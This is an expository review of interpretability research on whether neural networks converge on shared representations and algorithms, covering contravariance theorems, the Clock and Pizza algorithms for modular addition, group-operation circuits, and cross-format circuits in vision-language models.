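Huh and colleagues argued that demanding tasks leave fewer solutions, an idea that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called the contravariance principle in 2024. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns it into theorems about two kinds of match. Layers from two networks are *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one layer's activity into the other's. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match one to one, apart from order and scale.

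Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every unit the task uses in the earlier layer must have a match in the other network. The reason is easiest to see with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph bends at zero. Suppose one network applies ReLU to x and y, while the other applies it to x + y and x − y. Both have the same information before this step, but the first network's outputs bend where x or y is zero, and the second's bend along the diagonals. No linear map can move or remove a bend, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned.

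The share of units that match is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of active, useful units with which any network of that design could do the task equally well. If a task needs 800 such units and the layer has 1,000, at least 80 per cent must match. In the theorem, a hard task is one for which m is large.

The second theorem adds the condition that the networks are *minimal*, meaning roughly that no layer has redundant units. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are strongly aligned at every earlier one, except for rare settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". Real networks match only approximately at the last layer, so they also prove an approximate version. If e is the mismatch there, the share of units that match with accuracy θ is at least

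1 − (e² × L² × L² × …) / ((1 − θ)² × d)

with one factor of L² for each step back. L is the most by which the mismatch can grow in a step, and it can differ from step to step. Let e = 1, θ = 0.9, d = 1,000 and L = 2 throughout. One step back, the formula guarantees that 60 per cent of units match. Two steps back, the result is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for standard networks, which leaves open how much the theorem promises about a model with dozens of layers.

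They extend the results to transformers. Attention heads and feed-forward units should match, but the individual coordinates of the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) need not. They suggest this is why an earlier search for matching coordinates in vision transformers found none.

Nobody has established that real networks are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi think that large models probably use much of their capacity, because making them larger still improves their predictions. This is weak evidence because extra units can help even if many of the existing ones are redundant. They propose more direct tests, such as removing units or narrowing a layer to see how much capacity the task requires. Training might also favour the rare weight settings that the theorem excludes, though they see no reason to expect this.

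The theory fits one earlier experiment well. Image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinear step, moved apart after it, and came together again at the next layer. Those networks all learned the same task. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less alignment between models that learn different tasks about the same world, such as an image model and a language model, but they have no theorem for this case yet.

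Their work gives another reason why measures disagree. Suppose one network has a single unit for dogs and another has ten copies of it. The distinct units match, but the copies give dogs ten times the weight in the second network's table of dot products, which can make CKA low.

### The same information used differently

Two models can represent their inputs in the same way but compute their answers differently. For example, two networks might each have a layer that represents a fruit's colour and shape in exactly the same way, but the later layers of one identify bananas by colour and those of the other by shape. Every similarity measure would give those layers a perfect score, and if all the bananas in the test are yellow, the networks' answers would match too. To expose the difference, a researcher would have to show the networks a green banana or use activation patching to change only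 the colour information.

Networks can also behave alike when their representations do not match, as in two studies from 2025 that Koepke and colleagues cite. Separately trained networks can even use different algorithms for the same task. For networks that meet their conditions, the contravariance theorems would rule out much of this variety, because they imply that units match throughout the network.

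*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose a unit responds to horses and also to cows seen at dusk. Its activity correlates with "horse", but more strongly with "horse or cow at dusk". Correlation alone can't show whether the unit represents horses and sometimes makes mistakes, or represents the wider category. Measures such as CKA have the same limitation. The paper recommends looking at the role a representation plays in a task.

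How much an interpreter would gain from convergence depends on the kind. If two models share only neighbours, a researcher could carry over rough labels, such as which groups of inputs concern animals. A linear map would allow more. Suppose that z_B = T z_A + c, where z_A and z_B are the two models' vectors for the same input, and that a weighted sum w · z_B detects mentions of medicines in model B. Then

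w · z_B = (Tᵀw) · z_A + w · c

so the weights Tᵀw detect the same thing in model A, and nobody has to label new examples. Text embedding models already seem close enough for this, but image and language models do not, at least for fine distinctions.

It would be even more useful if individual units matched across models, because an explanation of what one unit does would then be a specific, testable hypothesis about its counterpart. Researchers have looked for such matches by comparing sparse autoencoder features in transformers and in Mamba, a state-space model, and the natural abstraction hypothesis in alignment theory predicts a similar correspondence for concepts in general. A detector transferred from one model to another would still show only that the information is present in the second model, not that the model uses it.

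## Whether the same task produces the same algorithm

To compare the algorithms that networks learn, and not just their representations, researchers need a task simple enough that they can work out every step a trained network takes. They usually choose modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must find the remainder when a + b is divided by p. If every network that mastered this task used the same algorithm, an explanation of one would apply to all of them.

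### Two ways to add on a circle

At the start of training, the numbers are arbitrary symbols, each with a random vector. Training tends to arrange these vectors in circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as a robust regularity across studies of the task. On each circle, the number a sits at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k, called the circle's *frequency*, sets the angle between successive numbers. With 12 numbers and k = 1, each step is 30 degrees, as on a clock face. With k = 5, each step is 150 degrees, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies.

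In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer used these circles. The algorithm, now known as the Clock, adds the two angles. It relies on the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

and a similar one for the sine, so the network has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

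Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an alternative that needs no multiplication. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint's direction reveals the sum, but at half the angle. The network can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any t. The score for answer c is then

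|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, the factor for 3 and 4 is cos 15° = 0.97. The correct answer, 7, scores 1 under the Clock and 0.97 under the Pizza, while 8 scores 0.87 and 0.84, so both algorithms select 7. But 3 and 9 lie opposite each other, so the factor is cos 90° = 0 and every answer scores zero under the Pizza. Their midpoint is the centre of the dial. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint but a different sum, so no later step could distinguish the two pairs using the midpoint alone.

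The answer then has to come from other circles. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, an odd number, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, and pairs that were nearly opposite on one circle were usually closer on another. A 12-hour dial is harder because every odd frequency puts 3 and 9 opposite each other, and every even frequency gives 12 and 6 the same score. The "accompanying pizza", a variant the researchers found in their networks, would solve this problem. It places the numbers at twice the usual spacing and reverses the midpoint, but keeps the answers at the usual spacing. Its score is −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)). For 3 and 9 the first factor is 1, so 12 scores highest. For 3 and 4 it is −0.87, so the correct answer, 7, scores lowest, and an ordinary circle would have to outweigh that.

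Zhong and colleagues checked which formula fitted two trained transformers that had both solved the task. In one of them, they had replaced attention with a constant that weighted every position equally. When they kept only one of that network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, whereas the network with standard attention was still perfectly accurate with three.

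### What moved networks from one algorithm to the other

The researchers then trained transformers between these two extremes. If M is the table of weights that attention would normally use and J is a table of ones, they used

αM + (1 − α)J

where α, the *attention rate*, runs from 0 to 1. To classify the results, they measured how similarly the scores responded to small changes in the vectors for a and b. The Pizza treats the two vectors alike, whereas the Clock multiplies them together. The similarity was 99 per cent in the network with constant attention and 33 per cent in the standard one.

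At low attention rates most networks with circles resembled the Pizza, and at high rates most resembled the Clock. The change was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a higher rate before they switched. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that attention can multiply, while the other layers use the ReLU function, which easily produces absolute values. Widening the network strengthens those layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

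Circles were also less common in these experiments than the other studies suggest. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict standard for circularity, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. Any claim that all networks solve modular addition the same way has to account for these cases.

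### Was the Clock ever there?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm after all. They start from a simple formula for the input to each neuron in the first ReLU layer:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

The *phases* φ and φ′ determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most. If they are equal, the formula becomes

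2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

which depends only on the Pizza's midpoint. All the neurons with that frequency together then represent a disc, the area inside the circle. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep the positions of a and b separate, and together represent a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, which one gets by adding the two positions. The Clock would need inputs that depend only on a + b, and neither arrangement of phases produces them.

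The phases almost always matched in both kinds of transformer, across hundreds of trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' networks of each kind. In both, two directions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation among neurons that shared a frequency, as a disc requires. Only a plain network that received the two vectors side by side, instead of combining them first, formed a torus.

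This is strong evidence that the standard transformer does not have a Clock in its first ReLU layer, but weaker evidence about the rest of the calculation. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than the distance between a and b. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that distance affects the final scores in both, but that doesn't explain why it matters so much more in the network with constant attention. The difference in how the networks respond to small changes may also be real. Two networks can produce the same disc for the 59 numbers they have seen and still react differently when a researcher moves a number's vector to a point that no number occupies.

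### Shuffling five objects

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks that involve combining two members of a mathematical *group*, which is a set of things that one can combine and undo, such as turns of a dial or ways of shuffling objects. For example, a network can learn to take two of the 120 possible shuffles of five objects and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

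In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. In mathematics, a *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that the product of two members' matrices is the matrix for their combination. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

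Chughtai and colleagues found signs of the algorithm in two architectures trained on seven groups. In one network that had learned to combine shuffles, removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the most important product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But a group has several basic representations, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different ones. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for *weak* universality, in which networks share general principles, and against *strong* universality, in which they share the same features and circuits.

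*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on shuffles with the same architecture and came to a different conclusion. It found no evidence that networks store or multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, most neurons responded to *cosets*, which are certain sets of shuffles, such as all those that put object 5 in position 1.

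The simplest cosets divide the shuffles into even ones, which take an even number of swaps, and odd ones. Let an even shuffle count as 1 and an odd one as −1. One neuron receives the first shuffle's value minus the second's. It gets 2 if the first is even and the second odd, −2 if the first is odd and the second even, and 0 if they match. The combined shuffle is odd in the first two cases, but the ReLU turns −2 into 0, so this neuron detects only the first case and the network needs another neuron for the second. Similar neurons test whether a particular object could be in a particular position, and 25 such tests are enough to identify any shuffle of five objects.

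The coset account predicts that if the ReLU is discarding useful information, replacing it with an absolute value should help, because −2 would become 2 instead of 0. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account doesn't predict this improvement. The coset account can also explain much of the evidence for matrices, because counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives totals that correlate with the sums of the matrices' diagonals.

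### A common account and a test of it

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts were partly right. The matrices for shuffling five objects can act on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, rearranging them just as the shuffles rearrange the objects. The networks had learned sets of vectors like these, with at least one neuron for each pair of vectors in a set. Each neuron's response combines entries from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed, because many different shuffles move a given vector to the same place.

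The new account explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues: networks learn one representation far more often than another with the same number of dimensions. The common one needs at least five vectors and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether each explanation was complete enough to guarantee a network's accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles always measures accuracy, but someone who understands the network should have a faster method. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, checks that it gives the right answers, and calculates how far the real network could differ from it. Of 100 networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95 per cent accuracy, in about a third of the time that trying every pair took. About half received no useful guarantee. The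 program for the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network.

Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the program might make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But when the researchers inspected the networks that failed, many did not fit the new account. In some, the neurons did not all project the vectors in the same direction, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Yet all 100 networks had the neuron-level patterns that the two earlier teams had described. So networks with the same architecture, task and types of neuron can still combine those neurons differently.

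Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction. An intervention supports one account over another only if the two predict different results.

### One template for all of them

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) offers the broadest description so far. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one replace a calculation on a large dial with several on smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, a number on a 12-hour dial is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 3 + 4, those remainders are 1 and 3. Of the numbers on the dial that leave 1 after division by 3 (1, 4, 7 and 10), only 7 leaves 3 after division by 4.

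These lists are cosets. A dial with 59 positions has no useful cosets because 59 is prime, but a neuron with a given frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and several circles together identify the correct one. They see the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of this template, much as the same search procedure can be written with different data structures.

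The template predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that it picks m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the number of positions on the dial. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. Squaring the size of the dial, to 3,481 positions, raises the requirement only to eight. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. When the researchers replaced neurons with sine curves fitted to them, many networks remained perfectly accurate.

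For modular addition, this is partly a shared-mechanism unification. The networks have the same kind of neuron in the first layer, and they combine frequencies for the same reason. A network that memorised the sums, or added by carrying digits, would not fit the account. But the template specifies little about how a network combines a and b, which is the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues' measurements suggest that this step can vary after the first layer. Simple sine curves in a and b described the later layers of plain networks well, but in deeper transformers many later neurons also carried cos(w(a + b)), the quantity that the Clock calculates.

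Networks with a single hidden layer and a fixed code for each number, instead of a learned vector, also fall outside the prediction. They learn every available frequency, which is 29 for a dial of 59. Adding a layer or learned vectors reduces this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

The extension to other groups is closer to a formal unification. They point out that approximate cosets include exact ones, so Stander and colleagues' circuits for shuffles fit the same description. But their definition allows approximate cosets of any length, up to the whole dial, so the term excludes very little without the sine curves. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets, but they have not tested the groups between dials and shuffles. Wu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because coset patterns appeared in all 100 of their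 networks but the full algorithm fitted only about half.

The disc and the torus raise a similar issue. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues defend universality by suggesting that networks learn either a universal shape or a flattened version of it. For the two kinds of transformer, this is a specific claim about the same layer, and they measured the shapes there. But the definition of universality becomes less strict each time researchers widen it to include another kind of network.

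### Many explanations of one network

Disputes like these are harder to settle because the usual criteria for a good explanation do not always pick out just one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. One can calculate XOR as "A or B, and not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways.

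The researchers searched in two directions. In the first, they started from the network and tested every circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that calculated XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A reading was valid if a neuron's activity, divided into 0s and 1s, always matched the gate's correct output. The circuits had 45,543 valid readings in all, an average of 535.8 each.

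They also began with two XOR algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They tested each candidate with a method like activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one valid reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. But when a network was trained on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, perhaps because fewer neurons were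 available for each gate. If the same holds in large models, a general model could have fewer valid explanations than a specialised one, though these networks are far too small to establish that.

These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit a network. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, but the network may contain two copies of it. Also, a circuit that can produce the output on its own may not be the one that produces it in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

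One reply is that several explanations of the same network may be acceptable. Physicists can describe the motion of objects with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so they don't need to reject either. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it helps people predict and control what the network does.

The reply is reasonable for managing a single network but works less well for comparing networks. If each of two networks has thousands of valid explanations, a researcher looking for a particular algorithm in both has a good chance of finding it, and another researcher could just as easily find a different algorithm in each. A claim that networks share an algorithm therefore needs a criterion that some pairs of networks would fail.

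### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require stating the algorithm. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can examine every such network, so the test uses a sample.

To test whether two models use the same algorithm, researchers first make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect its performance on the task. The variants should use the same algorithm as the original. They then check whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Representations are closer if a linear map converts one set into the other more accurately. If the two models share an algorithm, the variant and the other model should each be closer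 about half the time. Otherwise, the variant should nearly always be closer.

Each round makes this comparison once from each model's side. If a model is closer to its own variant s times in n rounds, the score, which Sun and Toneva call *congruity*, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if the model's own variant is closer in 100 of them, 0.5 if it is closer in 150, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

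Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Models with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it can also reflect partial similarity.

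They then compared two families of language model, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. Earlier researchers had found that the families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The largest Pythia model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched one with 160 million, which suggests that researchers could study the small model to learn about the large one.

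The method can also compare tasks. In GPT-2, predicting the next word had a congruity of 0.48 with identifying parts of speech. Congruity was significantly higher for predicting closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for predicting articles and prepositions.

The results for the hand-written programs are more convincing than those for language models. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in architecture and training data as well as in their circuits, so a low score between families might reflect any of these differences. Models from the same family also tend to have similar representations anyway. To make variants, researchers must first find a circuit so that they know which parts of the model don't matter, but Méloux and colleagues showed that many circuits can fit equally well.

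Modular addition would be a harder test for the method, because networks from a single family may use different algorithms. Transformers with low and high attention rates should have low congruity with each other if Zhong and colleagues are right, and high congruity, at least in the first ReLU layer, if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right. But the researchers would have to choose networks that had learned the same frequencies. No linear map turns a circle with one frequency into a circle with another, so two networks that both used the Pizza algorithm with different frequencies would appear to use different algorithms. They would actually do so only if the choice of frequencies is part of the algorithm rather than a detail of how a network carries it out.

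## Whether one model reuses the same parts across tasks

A single language model can add numbers, translate French and describe photographs. It might use the same internal parts for all three tasks, or largely separate parts for each. Hewitt, Thomas and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that one explanation can cover many tasks only if the tasks share mechanisms. Likewise, if the versions that developers adapt from one model share no mechanisms, researchers must study each version separately. The scale from "one model" to "many models" that Fishman and Hancox-Li use comes from this Stanford report.

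Hewitt and colleagues thought it unlikely that the parameters GPT-3 used for arithmetic had much to do with those it used to translate English into French. They suggested that researchers could look for sharing by finding the mechanism a model uses to add two numbers, then checking whether the model also uses it as a step in solving word problems. If it does, the explanation of addition would cover part of a second task. That would also be evidence that the mechanism performs addition and isn't a shortcut that works only for sums written in digits.

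### Counting bananas in a list and in a photograph

Tasks that come in two formats allow a similar test. A *vision-language model* accepts both images and text, so it can count the bananas in a photograph or the times "banana" appears in a list. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits that three such models, Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, use for the two formats.

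The five tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its position in a scene, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. Each question came with either a picture or a text containing the same information. In all three models, a separate network turns the picture into a series of vectors, and the language model processes these together with the words of the question.

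For this study, a component was one attention head or one neuron at one position in the prompt. These models have far too many components for researchers to test each one with activation patching, so Nikankin and colleagues used *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect:

importance ≈ | (a′ − a) × slope |

Here a is the component's activity on the original prompt and a′ is its activity on a prompt with a different answer. The slope is how much the correct answer's lead over the other answer changes per unit of change in the component's activity. The lead is the correct answer's *logit* minus the other answer's, where logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If a neuron's activity is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the other, and the slope is −0.4, replacing the activity should reduce the lead by about 1.2. The calculation that finds gradients during training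 gives the slopes for all components at once. Because a slope can change between the two prompts, the researchers averaged it over five intermediate points.

They then built each circuit by adding components, highest-scoring first, until its *faithfulness* passed 80 per cent. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit reproduces when the researchers replace the activity of everything else. Suppose the correct answer leads by 6 in the full model and trails by 4 when they replace the activity of every component. A circuit that brings the lead back up to 4 has a faithfulness of (4 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.8, or 80 per cent. On average, the text circuits contained 7 per cent of the components and the image circuits 15 per cent, partly because a picture takes up more positions.

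To measure overlap, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components in both circuits by the number in either, and corrected for the overlap expected between random circuits of the same sizes. The overlap between a task's text and image circuits averaged only 18 per cent. There was almost none at the positions holding the data (the picture or its text equivalent). Overlap was about 12 per cent at the positions holding the question, although the question was worded the same in both formats. It was highest, at 38 per cent, at the final position, where the model produces its answer.

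Two circuits that share few components could still do the same work, so the researchers swapped portions between them. For a text prompt, they kept the text circuit's components at the data and final positions and the image circuit's components at the question positions. They replaced the activity of everything else, as before. They did the reverse for image prompts, and repeated the swap for the data positions and for the final position. A score of 0 meant the borrowed components did no better than random ones, and a score of 1 meant they did as well as the originals.

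Exchanging the question or answer components made little difference, but exchanging the data components reduced performance to the level obtained with random components. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models process the question and produce the answer in equivalent ways for both formats, but process the data differently.

This suggested a reason the models were usually more accurate on text. As a picture's vectors pass through the layers, they become more similar to the vectors for the matching text, but only after later positions in the prompt have already received most of the picture information they use. The researchers therefore ran each image prompt twice. They recorded the picture's vectors in a late layer during the first run and inserted them into an early layer during the second.

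With the best choice of layers, this raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32 per cent of the gap with text. Gains reached 17.8 points for Pixtral on judging sentiment, but no model gained more than 2.4 points on factual recall. Processing the image twice might account for some of the improvement, but the same procedure produced smaller gains on text prompts in about 79 per cent of cases. This supports the researchers' account of where the two formats diverge, though most of the gap remains unexplained.

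### Two sets of parts for one job

Whether a model has one mechanism for counting or two depends on what we treat as the same mechanism. Shared-mechanism unification requires the same parts to do the same work, and by that definition these models share fairly little between pictures and text. Yet an explanation of how a model processes the question in one format would mostly hold for the other, though the neurons involved would differ.

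Knowing what computation a model performs may be enough to predict its behavior, but changing that behavior requires knowing which parts perform the computation. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget where a landmark is might disable the neurons that retrieve the location from the landmark's name, but the model might still retrieve it from a photograph.

The low overlap may also make the circuits look more separate than they are. Suppose ten neurons do nearly the same job and any three of them are enough. The first three might score highest on text prompts and the next three on image prompts. The two circuits would then share no neurons, even though all ten were active for both formats and swapping the two trios would work perfectly. Nikankin and colleagues see a form of redundancy in their results.

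Low overlap and successful exchange could come from a common pool of interchangeable neurons or from two separate mechanisms with the same design. One way to distinguish them would be to disable the text circuit's components in an otherwise complete model and then test it on images. Only performance on text should suffer if the mechanisms are separate. If the neurons are a common pool, performance on both formats should suffer to a similar degree, or neither should suffer much.

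### A common code for several languages

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model's early layers convert different kinds of input into a common space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. The middle layers work in this space, and the last layers convert the result into the required output format. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that one region of the human brain combines what a person knows from sight, hearing and other sources.

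One study compared the representations of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations in four language models. A sentence and its translation had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. Unlike the earlier comparisons between separately trained networks, this one didn't require mapping one set of representations onto another, because each model processed both languages.

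A second experiment used the *logit lens*, which converts an earlier layer's activity into probabilities for the next token, using the step the model normally applies only to its last layer. Llama-3, which was trained mainly on English, processed 1,000 Chinese passages. From about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the network, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse when it processed English. In BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, neither language dominated the middle layers, but translations still had similar representations. A common space therefore doesn't seem to require a dominant language.

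The same approach worked for arithmetic. "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with other values. A model already gives a numeral and its name similar vectors, but that wouldn't explain this, because the two expressions add different numbers. The model seems to represent the value of the sum in a way that doesn't depend entirely on which numbers were added or how they were written. Wu and colleagues also found signs of a common space for code, images and sound.

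The researchers also tested whether the model uses these similar representations or whether they are only a by-product of training. While the model processed one kind of input, they altered its activity in the common space using another kind, such as English. The output changed as they predicted, which shows that later layers use what the common space contains. A later part that responds to the representation of "eight" can therefore respond to it whichever kind of input it came from, but the experiment doesn't show that the same parts respond each time. Nikankin and colleagues also found that representations of pictures come to resemble those of text in later layers, which is compatible with a common space, but the components that used this information were mostly different for pictures and text.

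Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found a more specific kind of sharing. They studied how a question placed before a picture changes a model's representation of the picture. The pictures contained a few coloured shapes, and the questions were about how many shapes had a certain property, whether a certain shape was present, or what lay to one side of a given shape. In the main experiments, on Qwen 2.5 VL, a simple classifier could detect whether the question referred to an object from that object's representation in the middle and later layers. Without the question, the classifier did no better than chance, even when the text before the picture described all the objects.

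The researchers then calculated a *reference vector*, the average difference between an object's representation when a question referred to it and when it did not. Adding this vector to a blue cross could make the model count the cross among the green shapes and answer 2 instead of 1. Subtracting it from the only green shape could change the answer to 0. These interventions changed about 60 per cent of the correct answers on the counting task and nearly all of the correct answers on the other two.

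A reference vector from one task usually worked on the others too. The exception was the vector from questions about position, which did not transfer well to counting. Vectors from the simple drawings also worked on photographs. This is causal evidence that the model marks relevant objects in much the same way for different tasks. However, the researchers added the vector across 15 layers at a time, so they did not isolate the components that write or read the mark.

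Song and colleagues also found that asking the model to focus on shape strengthened its representation of each object's shape more than its representation of the object's colour, and asking about colour did the opposite. Removing these changes made the model less confident in its answers. So how a model represents a picture depends partly on the task, which makes it harder to find one fixed visual mechanism that serves every question.

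### Many narrow rules for one task

Evidence that models use a patchwork of parts appears even within single tasks. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or narrow rules, instead of one general procedure such as adding digits and carrying. For 26 + 42, for example, one neuron could raise the scores of all answers between 60 and 70, and another could raise the scores of all answers ending in 8. Neither neuron can add, but 68 is the only answer whose score both would raise.

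An explanation of arithmetic would then be a long list of rules, and finding that it works for some sums would be weaker evidence that it works for others. But a model that uses many rules for one task might still reuse them in other tasks. For example, the neuron that favours answers ending in 8 might do the same in word problems or in calculations with dates. Anyone running Hewitt and colleagues' test would then have to check which rules carry over, because there would be no single addition mechanism to look for.

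The standard way of finding circuits can hide this kind of variety, because it averages the importance of each connection over all the examples of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrated the problem by mixing addition with a task that involved remembering what was in a box after reading, for example, that one box held a key and another held a rose. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, slightly worse than no circuit, and the circuit for boxes scored only 0.12 on addition.

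The researchers then looked for a single circuit in an equal mix of the two tasks. Its faithfulness scores were 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as those of the separate circuits. Of its connections, 28 per cent appeared in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the boxes circuit, so it was largely the two joined together. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful without being a single mechanism. Each of Nikankin and colleagues' circuits could likewise combine several ways of doing a task.

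Rai and colleagues then varied the examples within each of four tasks by changing their wording, subject or complexity. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others, using GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one extreme case, the circuit for naming the contents of the first box scored 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth box.

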